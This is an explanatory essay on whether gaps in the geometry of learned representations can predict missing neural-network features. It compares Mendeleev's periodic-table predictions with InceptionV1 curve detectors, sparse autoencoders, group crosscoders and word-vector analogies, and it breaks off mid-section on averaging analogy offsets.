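# Predicting missing features from gaps in the geometry of learned representations

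## What it means to predict a missing feature

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, by turning it into long lists of numbers and transforming those lists layer after layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. They have found that a concept often has its own direction in the space of these numbers, and that the directions for related concepts sometimes form a regular shape. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle in some language models, and *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form a rough parallelogram in some sets of word vectors.

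In the nineteenth century, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table where the pattern implied elements nobody had found, and he described what those elements should be like. Several were later discovered. It is much less clear whether a gap in the geometry of a network's representations can lead researchers to an unknown feature in the same way.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

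An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input. A list of *n* numbers is also a vector, a point in *n*-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in that space, usually as a direction, and the further the activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made this the first of three claims, which they labelled speculative, in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. Some concepts need more than one dimension. The values of a concept like the time of day may lie along a curve or a surface, which researchers call a *representation manifold*.

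Olah and colleagues call it *superposition* when a network spreads one feature over many neurons that also represent other features. InceptionV1, for example, builds a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads it over neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. This works because an *n*-dimensional space has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference.

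Superposition makes single neurons hard to read. The usual tool for separating the mixture is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a long list. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, each vector $d_i$ has length 1, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. The vectors $d_i$ make up the SAE's *dictionary*. A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary together with its strength $f_i(x)$. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small on average:

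$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by $\lambda$ is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The formula doesn't require the dictionary to contain every feature the network has. Omitting a rare feature adds little to the average error, so an SAE may leave it out.

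### Slots, gaps and the four steps

A *regularity* is a geometric rule that several known features obey, such as equal spacing on a circle. A *slot* is a position that a feature could occupy under the rule, and a *gap* is a slot with no known feature. Suppose seven neurons respond to the same curve at different orientations, spaced 45 degrees apart except for one jump of 90 degrees. Equal spacing then gives a slot in the middle of that jump. The rule is necessary because activation space is almost entirely empty, so empty space alone does not indicate a slot.

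A gap prediction takes four steps:

1. Fit a rule to the features already known.
2. Find a slot that none of them fills.
3. Write down the vector expected there and the behaviour that should go with it: which inputs should activate the feature, and how the network's output should change when a researcher adds the vector to an activation during a run (a form of *steering*).
4. Search for the feature by a method that did not use the rule.

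The inputs whose activations lie furthest along a slot's vector are weak evidence for a predicted feature. Every direction has such inputs, and a person with a concept in mind can often read it into the top few. An independent search, in which someone trained an SAE without knowing the rule and one of its latents pointed to the slot, would be far more convincing.

Interpretability research has drawn the comparison with chemistry before. *Zoom In* uses the phrase "periodic table of visual features", in a weaker sense, when it discusses universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features. Olah and colleagues suggest that if the strongest form of this hypothesis were true, researchers could catalogue features across models. Their table would be a shared inventory, and they do not predict any feature from a blank in it. They also call their evidence for universality anecdotal,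 since it consists of two families of low-level detectors that recur in several image networks. They come closer to Mendeleev when they hope that artificial networks might one day predict features that biologists then find in brains, but such a prediction would carry a known feature from one system to another without using a gap.

### Eka-silicon

Mendeleev ordered the 63 elements he recognised in 1869 by atomic weight, saw that similar chemical behaviour recurs at intervals, and placed similar elements in columns. He left a blank where the next element by weight belonged further along. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, counts 29 blanks in an early version of the table, four of them with an atomic weight filled in (44, 68, 72 and 100). The blank at 72 was below silicon, and Mendeleev named the missing element eka-silicon, using the Sanskrit word for "one".

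*Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) describes the method as interpolation from the lighter and heavier elements of the same family and from neighbours along the row. In its family, eka-silicon fell between silicon (atomic weight 28) and tin (118), and the midpoint of those weights is 73. In its row, it was the second of two blanks between zinc (65) and arsenic (75), and three equal steps from zinc to arsenic put it at about 71.7. Both estimates are close to the 72 that Mendeleev predicted.

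Mendeleev explained more of his reasoning for eka-boron, the element later named scandium, and Kak reprints it in English in *Mendeleev and the Periodic Table of Elements*. The gap fell between calcium, with an atomic weight near 40, and titanium, which Mendeleev put at 50, so he predicted a weight of nearly 45. Calcium chloride has a volume of 49 and titanium chloride 109, so he expected eka-boron chloride to have a volume close to 78. Scandium's atomic weight is 44.96.

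The German chemist Clemens Winkler identified germanium in 1886. Against the forecast for eka-silicon it compares as follows:

| Property | Eka-silicon (forecast) | Germanium (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.6 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.32 |
| Colour | grey | grey |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.23 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | under 100 °C | 86.5 °C |
| Density of the chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.88 |
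| Melting point | high | 938 °C |

Mendeleev's predictions for germanium were within 1% for atomic weight and 4% for density, but about 11% too high for the density of the oxide. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, count the melting point as a miss, since Mendeleev expected germanium to resist melting, but it melts at a fairly low temperature for such a material. They find a worse miss in gallium (eka-aluminium). Mendeleev placed its melting point between those of aluminium and indium, but it melts at 30 °C, far below both. Interpolation works well for properties that change smoothly between neighbouring elements, but the neighbours alone don't show when a property will not.

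Gallium is also the best example of an independent search. The French chemist Lecoq de Boisbaudran found it by spectroscopy in 1875 without having heard of the prediction, and he later maintained that knowing of it would have hindered him. When germanium was discovered, some chemists took it for eka-stibium, the missing relative of antimony. Stewart reports that Mendeleev himself proposed eka-cadmium. Two other chemists, Viktor von Richter and Lothar Meyer, matched it to eka-silicon. Finding something new is therefore separate from identifying which blank it fills, and the identification depends on how much the forecaster wrote down beforehand. Seifert argues in *Prediction and discovery in the search for chemical elements* that chemists used the blanks and their forecast properties both to decide what to look for and to judge when they could claim to have found it.

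### Mendeleev's whole record

Gallium, scandium and germanium are the best of Mendeleev's many predictions. Eric Scerri, a historian of chemistry, wrote in a 2014 comment on Oxford University Press's blog that Mendeleev predicted 18 elements and that chemists discovered 9 of them. An earlier count by Scerri, which Stewart discusses, has eight successes and seven failures. Lente lists 24 predictions, of which 10 correspond to real elements.

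The totals differ because it is hard to say what counts as one prediction. Mendeleev drew up at least 65 versions of the table, many of which he never published. Scerri and Worrall decline to give a total. They trace question marks at atomic weights 8 and 22 to an unpublished draft, and these match two of the failures on Lente's list. Even some successes are doubtful. Protactinium has nearly the weight Mendeleev gave for eka-tantalum, but chemists no longer place it under tantalum.

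Most of the failures have one of two causes, and the more common one is the rare earths. Mendeleev's long rows had room for 18 elements, which worked as far as barium. After barium comes a run of similar metals, the lanthanides, that fit none of his columns. He continued the columns through them anyway, which produced a nearly empty zone with slots for eka-molybdenum, eka-niobium, eka-cadmium, eka-iodine and eka-caesium, none of which exist. The heavier relatives of molybdenum, niobium and cadmium are tungsten, tantalum and mercury, which were already in his table beyond the empty zone.

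Stewart argues that these five failures should count as one mistake with several consequences, which leaves Mendeleev with a very good record. That seems a fair judgment of Mendeleev. But the raw rate, somewhere between 40% and a little over 50%, is a better guide for a chemist deciding which blank to search for, because each of the five failures would have led to a separate fruitless search.

The other cause is extrapolation. Late in life Mendeleev predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen. He thought one of them, newtonium, made up the ether, the medium that physicists had supposed light to travel through. He had no neighbour on the far side to interpolate from, so he used the ratios of atomic weights among the noble gases, which were 1.56 for xenon to krypton, 2.15 for krypton to argon and 9.5 for argon to helium. From these he got a ratio of 23.6 for helium to newtonium, which gave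 newtonium a weight of 0.17. Lente reconstructs the step as a parabola through the three known ratios. Any three such points lie exactly on a parabola, so the perfect fit was no evidence for the rule. The curve also turns back upwards within the range of the data.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have used this episode to argue over whether a theory gains more support from successfully predicting a fact than from *accommodating* one, which means fitting a fact already known. Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton held that prediction gives more support. In their account, chemists were lukewarm about Mendeleev's scheme when it fitted 62 known elements, but after two elements he had predicted were discovered, the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882. "Sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions," Lipton wrote. Maher added that two more elements barely enlarged the evidence,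 so chemists must have changed their attitude because those two were predictions.

Scerri and Worrall checked the medal citation and found no mention of any new element. Mendeleev also shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who had a similar table but predicted nothing from it. Their central argument concerns gallium, which Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered without using the table. He could as easily have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published. Gallium would then have been one more known element for the table to fit, and they see no reason why it would have supported the table any less.

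On their account, how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on whether anyone used the fact to build the theory. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy had to tune his model of the heavens to make the planets sometimes appear to move backwards, so this motion does little to support his model. It strongly supports Copernicus's model, where it follows from the motion of the Earth, even though astronomers had known of it for centuries.

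The historian Stephen Brush gives the other side some support. In the chemical journals and textbooks of the period, he found that mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. He concluded that many chemists did give extra credit for novelty, though far less than the 31 to 1 implied by Maher's view, on which two predictions outweighed 62 known elements. Scerri and Worrall dispute his reading of the evidence. Chemists may well have been more impressed by predictions, but that doesn't mean they were right to be, and Scerri and Worrall seem to have the better case about what should count.

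Their view applies directly to the study of networks, where researchers often run a *held-out test*, in which they hide a known item, predict its vector from the others and compare the prediction with the actual vector. If Scerri and Worrall are right, a hidden item can support a rule as well as an undiscovered one could, provided that it played no part in the choice of the rule. That condition is hard to meet, since someone who fits a circle with seven equal steps to six days of the week already knows that there are seven. Even a successful held-out test does not discover a new feature.

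Gaps in the periodic table also could not reveal the noble gases, because chemists knew none of them and the whole column was missing. When chemists identified the first, argon, in the 1890s, it had no place in the table, and Mendeleev at first took it for a form of nitrogen. Scerri and Worrall rate the accommodation of argon as at least as important as any of the predictions.

### Placing a known element

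Glushkovsky (2020), in *AI Discovering a Coordinate System of Chemical Elements*, repeated part of Mendeleev's exercise with an autoencoder, here a network that compresses each input to two numbers and rebuilds it from them. The two numbers serve as coordinates on a map. Glushkovsky trained the network on 64 elements known to Mendeleev and then fed it five that chemists identified later: germanium, technetium, europium, ytterbium and rhenium. It placed all five in gaps on the map. (Glushkovsky describes all five as elements that Mendeleev predicted. Stewart would not allow europium or ytterbium, which are lanthanides.)

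This is much easier than what Mendeleev did. The inputs were electron configurations, which describe how an element's electrons are arranged in shells. These largely determine an element's place in the modern table, and nobody knew them in 1869. Glushkovsky also had to supply each new element before the network could place it. An encoder gives a position to any input, so it cannot show that nothing belongs in a gap.

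Predicting a missing feature instead requires starting from an empty position and describing what belongs there. In a separate experiment, with a network trained on all 118 elements, Glushkovsky decoded a grid of unoccupied points near the real ones. After he removed duplicates, 171 configurations remained, 26 of which exactly matched elements the network had seen in training. The decoder doesn't enforce physical rules, such as the limit on how many electrons an orbital can hold. The map also had plenty of empty space but no rule for identifying which parts of it should contain an element.

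### Three explanations of a gap

When a slot in a network has no known feature, the network may have the feature even though the researchers' list of neurons or latents lacks it. This is a *gap in the catalogue*. Gallium was a gap of this kind before 1875, because the metal was in ore but chemists had not yet discovered it. Researchers might fill the gap with a larger dictionary or with a classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept.

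Another possibility is that the rule is sound but the network lacks the feature, perhaps because the feature wasn't useful for its training data. This is a *gap in the model*. A close analogy is technetium, which Mendeleev correctly predicted as eka-manganese. All its isotopes are radioactive, and any mineral deposits had decayed long before chemists began looking. Carlo Perrier and Emilio Segrè identified it in 1937 in molybdenum that had been exposed to high-energy radiation.

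Or the rule is wrong and there was never a slot, as with eka-caesium.

Finding the predicted feature shows that the catalogue was incomplete. A failed search doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, because it may have been too weak. To tell a gap in the model from a wrong rule, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the same position is filled in another network or after further training, and whether features have been found in the rule's other slots. In Mendeleev's periodic table, the blank for technetium had filled places on both sides, but the blanks after cerium formed a long unbroken run, from which he might have inferred that his columns were wrong.

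## Curve detectors: gaps in a family of orientations

The clearest case of a gap that researchers noticed and later filled comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier discussed in *Zoom In*. That essay opened Circuits, a project begun in 2020 to reverse-engineer the network neuron by neuron. The project's researchers most closely studied ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. They expected this to take a week, but it took months.

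Each of the ten neurons responds to a curved line or edge at a particular orientation. One might respond most to an arc like the top of a clock face, another to an arc like its left side. The orientations span a full 360 degrees because an arc turned upside down is a different arc. If someone slowly rotates an image of a curve, one neuron's response fades as another's grows. A representation that changes predictably like this when the input rotates is *rotationally equivariant*. InceptionV1's design doesn't require this equivariance; the network learned it while training to classify photographs. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another such family, whose neurons respond where fine detail meets coarse detail and together cover all 360 degrees.

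The regularity is that the same detector recurs at every orientation, so each orientation is a slot.

### Measuring a preferred orientation

To measure a neuron's preferred orientation, the Circuits researchers rotated photographs that excite it and plotted its response against the angle. The plot, called a tuning curve, has a single bump centred on the preferred orientation. Curves in the image about 45 degrees from that orientation produce almost no response, and curves further away inhibit the neuron.

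Photographs aren't labelled with the orientation or radius of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves. They varied the orientation and curvature step by step and recorded each neuron's response to every drawing. The best of these simple drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above a neuron's average response to photographs. The neurons tolerated a wide range of radii. Tight curves excited a neuron over a wider range of angles than shallow ones, which makes sense because a tight arc contains more orientations. Later studies of the family reused these drawings, so their results are easy to compare.

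There is good evidence that the ten neurons detect curves. Nick Cammarata, one of the Circuits researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a neuron had responded to them, and the images that excited it most were reliably curves. The images that excited it only weakly included many that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, although some of these contained faint curves on a closer look. *Curve Circuits* (2021) described a set of artificial curve neurons with hand-written weights, whose responses to the drawings approximate those of the natural neurons.

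### The empty arcs

The responses of the whole family fit on one circular plot, where the direction from the centre shows the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance shows the strength of the response. Each neuron appears as a petal. The 2020 plot for mixed3b has two large gaps between the petals at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers pointed out these gaps, but they also wrote that the curve detectors collectively span all orientations, which is only roughly true of the ten neurons alone.

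As a partial explanation for the gaps, they noted that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help cover the empty arcs.

The Circuits researchers had a rule and had found orientations that no known detector covered. They could have used the rule to predict a new feature, but they did not. The rule determines almost everything about how a missing detector would behave, which is that it should respond strongly to the same drawn arcs rotated to an empty angle and weakly to the rest. The rule is much less informative about how many detectors are missing and at which angles, because the ten neurons are not evenly spaced. A gap could hold one more detector or several, anywhere within it.

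The double-curve neurons were also a clue that the network might already have the missing detectors. Two very different curves seldom occupy the same spot in an image, so a neuron that responds to both could be carrying two single-curve features in superposition.

### New latents at the missing orientations

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the curve detector family with an SAE. InceptionV1 splits mixed3b into branches with different filter sizes, and earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Gorton trained the SAE on that branch alone, with eight latents per neuron, using images from ImageNet, the dataset on which InceptionV1 was trained. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions per image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. The SAE processed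 5 billion activations during training.

Gorton then ran the drawn curves from 2020 through the network and recorded how strongly each latent responded, again in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did, and their petals lay in several of the gaps on the circular plot.

This is close to an independent search, because the SAE's loss has no term for orientation, equal coverage or anything else in the rule. It is not fully independent, since Gorton knew about the gaps, chose the branch where curve detectors were most likely and selected which latents to plot. But Gorton could only select from latents the SAE had learned.

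The same SAE split neuron 359 of mixed3b, a double-curve neuron, mainly into three latents. Two responded to a single curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty (a larger $\lambda$ in the loss). As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose. This would be expected if the neuron carries two features in superposition. However, the trend covers only three SAEs and one neuron, and it also means that the features found depend on the choice of penalty.

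If this reading is right, the 2020 explanation is compatible with the new latents. Double-curve neurons would help cover the empty arcs by carrying single-curve features that have no neuron of their own, and the gaps would be in the catalogue.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it presents examples without systematically defending the general trend. It gives no count of the new curve latents and no figure for how much of the circle was empty before and after. The evidence consists of the drawings, photographs that activate each latent, and images optimised to activate it. These test what makes a latent respond, but not whether later layers of the network use it.

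The choice of branch was also less safe than Gorton first thought. Gorton later added an appendix describing SAEs trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, which showed many features spread across several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result stands, but an SAE trained on one branch will miss features spread over others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) builds on this work and reports that similar features tend to occur in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer, which could help researchers decide where to look for a missing member of a family.

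### Would an SAE fill any ring?

Finding features in the gaps is less impressive if an SAE puts latents all the way around any circle. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah explains why this might happen. If a concept varies continuously, every point on its representation manifold has its own direction in activation space, so the manifold amounts to an infinite collection of one-dimensional features. None of these directions is special. An SAE has to approximate them with a finite number of latents, which could be placed at many different points along the manifold.

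*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) tested this on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a plain circle and found that the latents spread out around it, each active on its own short arc. Adding more latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens. On data like these, someone who started with ten curve detectors and then trained a large enough SAE would see the gaps close regardless of what else was true of the network.

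But real features also vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance of the points from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The SAE probably used one latent for each direction along each axis, since a latent can't be negative. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, and here giving every orientation its own latent would not improve the SAE.

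Their evidence from InceptionV1 itself is ambiguous. They trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on all of mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of the latents pointed in nearly the same direction as their nearest neighbour. The SAE may have covered curved structures with closely packed latents, or it may have learned some latents twice, which this type of sparsity penalty does little to prevent.

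A language model provides some evidence against endless filling. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. They found ten features, each active over its own range of counts, and compared them to curve detectors. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts in very similar ways, so a larger dictionary did not just cut the same curve into finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, because counts cannot go below zero. If they are right, the result is only weak evidence against endless filling in curve detectors, because a circle of orientations has no such end point.

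New latents in the empty arcs seem to have been likely but not guaranteed. They still rule out the possibility that the network ignores curves at those angles, because an SAE learns from activations that the network actually produces, and a latent for curves that leave no trace in those activations would not lower its loss. A latent that responds selectively to curves at a formerly empty angle therefore shows that the network responds to those curves and distinguishes them from others, but not that it has a separate unit of representation at that angle. The double-curve neurons had already given some evidence of the first point in 2020, so Gorton mainly added a cleaner way to isolate the response.

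### One ring instead of many detectors

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the latest study of the family, argues that it never consisted of separate detectors. The study replaced the single vectors of an SAE's dictionary with *blocks*, small groups of vectors that switch on and off together. A block can represent a whole curve or surface. Its overall strength shows whether the concept is present, and its internal coordinates show the concept's value.

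Fel and colleagues repeated the test with drawn curves. The neurons covered the orientations coarsely. The latents of an ordinary SAE filled most of the gaps but still divided the circle into slices. A single block was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole ring. They conclude that the large number of curve latents is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a similar fragmentation in language models, where each latent covers only part of a manifold.

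The ring has a more complex shape than a plain circle. Fel and colleagues allowed the block 16 dimensions and split its response into harmonics, components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the drawn curve makes a full turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, and the researchers use it to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn.

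Any response can be split into harmonics, so finding some variance in the higher ones means little. To check, the researchers fed the same block an input containing only the first harmonic plus random noise, with as much noise as the real response had outside its first harmonic. The second and third harmonics then each had only about 0.04% of the variance, so the extra structure in the real response must come from the network.

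These harmonics also complicate the estimate of how many latents an SAE would use. Each harmonic needs two dimensions, so a ring built from three harmonics occupies six. At two latents per dimension, the SAE would use about a dozen latents, which is close to the size of the original family plus a few. This estimate is only suggestive because Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how SAEs behave on manifolds that ripple through many dimensions.

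The single block is a good argument against counting missing curve detectors. Atomic numbers are whole numbers, so no element can exist between gallium (31) and germanium (32). Orientation is continuous, so the number of latents in an empty arc depends on the dictionary as well as on the network. A better measure would be the share of orientations that strongly activate at least one known detector.

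Still, the block does not show that the network itself treats the ring as one thing. Fel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that activations are sums of low-dimensional manifolds, and they made the block more than large enough to hold the ring. Their claim about artefacts is about SAE latents and does not apply to the ten neurons. The neurons are parts of InceptionV1, each with its own connections to the next layer, so any full account of the network would have to explain their uneven spacing.

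### Finding a feature together with its rotated copies

People found the gaps in the curve family because they had spent months studying it. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, October 2024) proposed a way to find such families automatically. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once, for example from different layers. Gorton's version reconstructs the activations that the same image produces after different rotations and reflections.

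The method needs a *group* of transformations, which is a set that is complete in the sense that doing one after another always gives a third member of the set. Gorton used 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, each with and without a reflection, for a total of 32. Let $a(I)$ be the activation at one position for an image $I$, and $a(gI)$ the activation at the matching position after transformation $g$. The crosscoder computes its latents from the original image alone and uses them to predict the activation for every transformed copy:

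$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a(I) + c_i), \qquad \hat{a}(gI) = b_g + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,g}$$

Each latent here has a separate vector for each of the 32 transformations. For example, if a latent responds to an arc like the top of a clock face, its vector for a quarter turn describes how the layer represents that arc when it is turned to the side.

To find families, Gorton joined each latent's 32 vectors into one long vector $D_i$. Rotating a latent just moves these 32 pieces into a different order, so it is easy to test whether one latent is a rotated version of another:

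$$S_{ij} = \max_{g} \cos(D_i,\, g(D_j))$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so $S_{ij}$ is close to 1 if some rotation or reflection turns latent $j$ into latent $i$. When Gorton mapped the latents of mixed3b by this similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had grouped by hand. The latents of an ordinary SAE, which Gorton mapped by plain cosine similarity, showed some structure within the curve family but much fuzzier borders between families.

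The 32 vectors also show how long a family's cycle is. Gorton compared each latent's vectors and found that those of a curve detector matched again only after a full turn. Those of a line detector matched after half a turn, because a line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line. At steps of 22.5 degrees, a curve family therefore has slots for 16 orientations and a line family has slots for 8. Someone who assumed a full circle for lines would look for eight detectors that could not exist as separate features.

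Gorton used the method to sort latents into families and did not search for missing members, but it could supply the step that the Circuits researchers left out. For any known curve detector, the crosscoder provides a vector at each of the 16 orientations, including those where nobody has found a neuron or latent. A researcher could take the vector for an empty orientation and look for a match in a separately trained ordinary SAE. A close match would fill the gap. If there were no match but the vector was strong and distinct from its neighbours, the SAE's dictionary would probably be incomplete. A vector close to zero would suggest that the model itself has a gap and barely responds to curves at that angle.

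This would be a weaker prediction than Mendeleev's. The crosscoder learns the vector for an empty orientation from rotated images, so it measures the network's response there rather than inferring it from the neighbouring detectors. The method also works only where researchers already know a transformation that links the members of a family and can apply it to the input. Gorton suggests that it might work for changes of scale or hue, and that it could extend beyond images.

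## Word analogies: completing a parallelogram

Three corners of a parallelogram determine the fourth, so this rule is more precise than the one for curve detectors, which left open how many detectors were missing and at which angles. The best-known parallelograms occur among word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from a large body of text, and unlike an activation, it stays the same wherever the word appears. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah traces the intuition that directions are the meaningful units of a network back to these word-vector results and to earlier work.

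### The rule and the search

In an analogy, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, as man is to king as woman is to queen. If the step from *a* to *b* (the *offset*) equals the step from *c* to *d*, then

$$d = b - a + c$$

The right-hand side is a point in space, and a word rarely lies exactly on it. A search therefore compares the point with every word *w* in the vocabulary *V* and returns the closest by cosine, leaving out the three input words:

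$$\hat{d} = \underset{w \in V \setminus \{a,b,c\}}{\arg\max}\; \cos(w,\; b - a + c)$$

Suppose each vector has three numbers, with copper at (4, 1, 0), its symbol Cu at (4, 1, 1) and uranium at (1, 4, 0). The step from element to symbol is (0, 0, 1), so the symbol for uranium should be near (1, 4, 1). The vocabulary also contains plutonium and U, and U is some distance from that point because the letter has many other uses.

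| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| uranium | (1, 4, 0) | 0.97 |
| plutonium | (2, 4, 0) | 0.95 |
| U | (1, 2, 2) | 0.86 |
| Cu | (4, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| copper | (4, 1, 0) | 0.46 |

The closest word is uranium, which was part of the question. With the input words excluded, the closest is plutonium, followed by the correct answer. These numbers are invented, but *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) includes the same mistake among its example answers, beside the correct Zn for zinc and Au for gold.

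### How often it works

Mikolov and colleagues introduced two simple networks for learning word vectors, which became known as word2vec. Skip-gram, the better of the two on questions of meaning, learns by predicting the words up to ten places before and after the current one. To test the vectors, the researchers wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined them into questions. For example, a list of 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. The test had 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, covering 14 relations, and only an exact match counted as correct.

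The best skip-gram vectors had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on 6 billion words of news. One addition and one subtraction of these vectors gave the correct answer to 66.1% of the meaning questions and 65.1% of the grammar questions. This was a strong result for such simple arithmetic, because random guessing from a vocabulary of up to a million words would almost never succeed.

The original test also made word vectors look better than they were, because more than half of its meaning questions were about countries and their capitals, a relation that word vectors capture unusually well. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a broader test called the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among grammatical endings, word formation, dictionary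 relations such as synonymy, and facts about the world. They trained GloVe, an alternative to word2vec, which answered 80.4% of the original questions correctly but only 28.5% of those in BATS.

The accuracies for individual relations come from a simpler model, which counts how often words occur near each other and compresses the table of counts. This model averaged 22.1%, and its pattern of easy and hard relations was similar to GloVe's.

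| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Verb and -ing form | follow : following | 71% |
| Comparative | strong : stronger | 61% |
| Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Animal and young | cat : kitten | 2% |
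| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |
| Noun and -less form | life : lifeless | 0% |

Even on the male–female relation, the source of the famous king and queen example, the method succeeded only a quarter of the time. The zero for *-less*, a pattern any English speaker could complete, is less surprising given that these models learn nothing about spelling and that *life* and *lifeless* appear in rather different sentences. On questions about meaning, a typical mistake was to answer with another form of an input word, such as *potatoes* instead of *brown* for "cherry is to red as potato is to what?"

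### What happens without the ban

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, let the search return the input words. The word closest to the predicted point was then *c* in 93% of cases and *b* in 5%. The offset was usually too small, or too inaccurate, to reach a new word. With the ban on input words in place, the search may simply return *c*'s nearest neighbour, which for a singular noun is often its plural.

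To measure this effect, Linzen tried methods that ignore part of the question. Returning the nearest neighbour of *c*, without using *a* or *b*, correctly answered 70% of the plural questions. Moving in the wrong direction, to *a* − *b* + *c*, still answered 45% of them. Over the whole test, on one set of vectors, the full method scored 60%, the nearest neighbour of *c* scored 24%, and adding *b* to *c* without subtracting *a* scored 31%. So only about half of the full method's score depends on the full offset.

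Linzen also reversed the questions. An offset is equally long in both directions, so a consistent one should work as well from state to city as from city to state. But accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%. A state has many cities, so the reversed question has no single answer, which could explain the drop. It can't explain why accuracy on the common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, because each country has only one capital.

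Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on BATS without the ban, and *c* was again the most likely answer. They also found that accuracy was highest when the correct word was close to the input words.

We can use geometry to judge how much to infer from the 93%. The predicted point is $\lVert b-a\rVert$ away from *c* and $\lVert (d-c)-(b-a)\rVert$ away from *d*. The second distance is the amount by which the two offsets disagree, so the search ranks *c* above *d* whenever this disagreement is larger than the first offset. If the offsets have equal length, that happens when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. This argument uses straight-line distance, which ranks words in the same order as cosine if all the word vectors have the same length. In hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated offsets would usually be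 close to 90 degrees apart. Offsets 70 degrees apart would therefore be quite similar, but the search would still return *c*.

Linzen's result is compatible with a real but weak regularity. A search for missing features can go wrong in the same way, because a latent near a predicted slot may be there only because it resembles the known feature *c*. Researchers would need to compare their results with those of a search around *c* alone.

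### Averaging over many pairs

Much of the disagreement comes from individual words. Rogers and colleagues asked which word is to *marry* as *reacquire* is to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other verb pairs. Only the pair *apply* and *reapply* gave *remarry*. The others gave *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*.

The natural remedy is to average the offsets of *n* known pairs:

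$$\hat{d} \approx c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i)$$

Differences specific to one pair should then partly cancel. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging ten pairs raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) tested the idea on BATS by hiding two of a relation's 50 pairs at a time and averaging the other 48.

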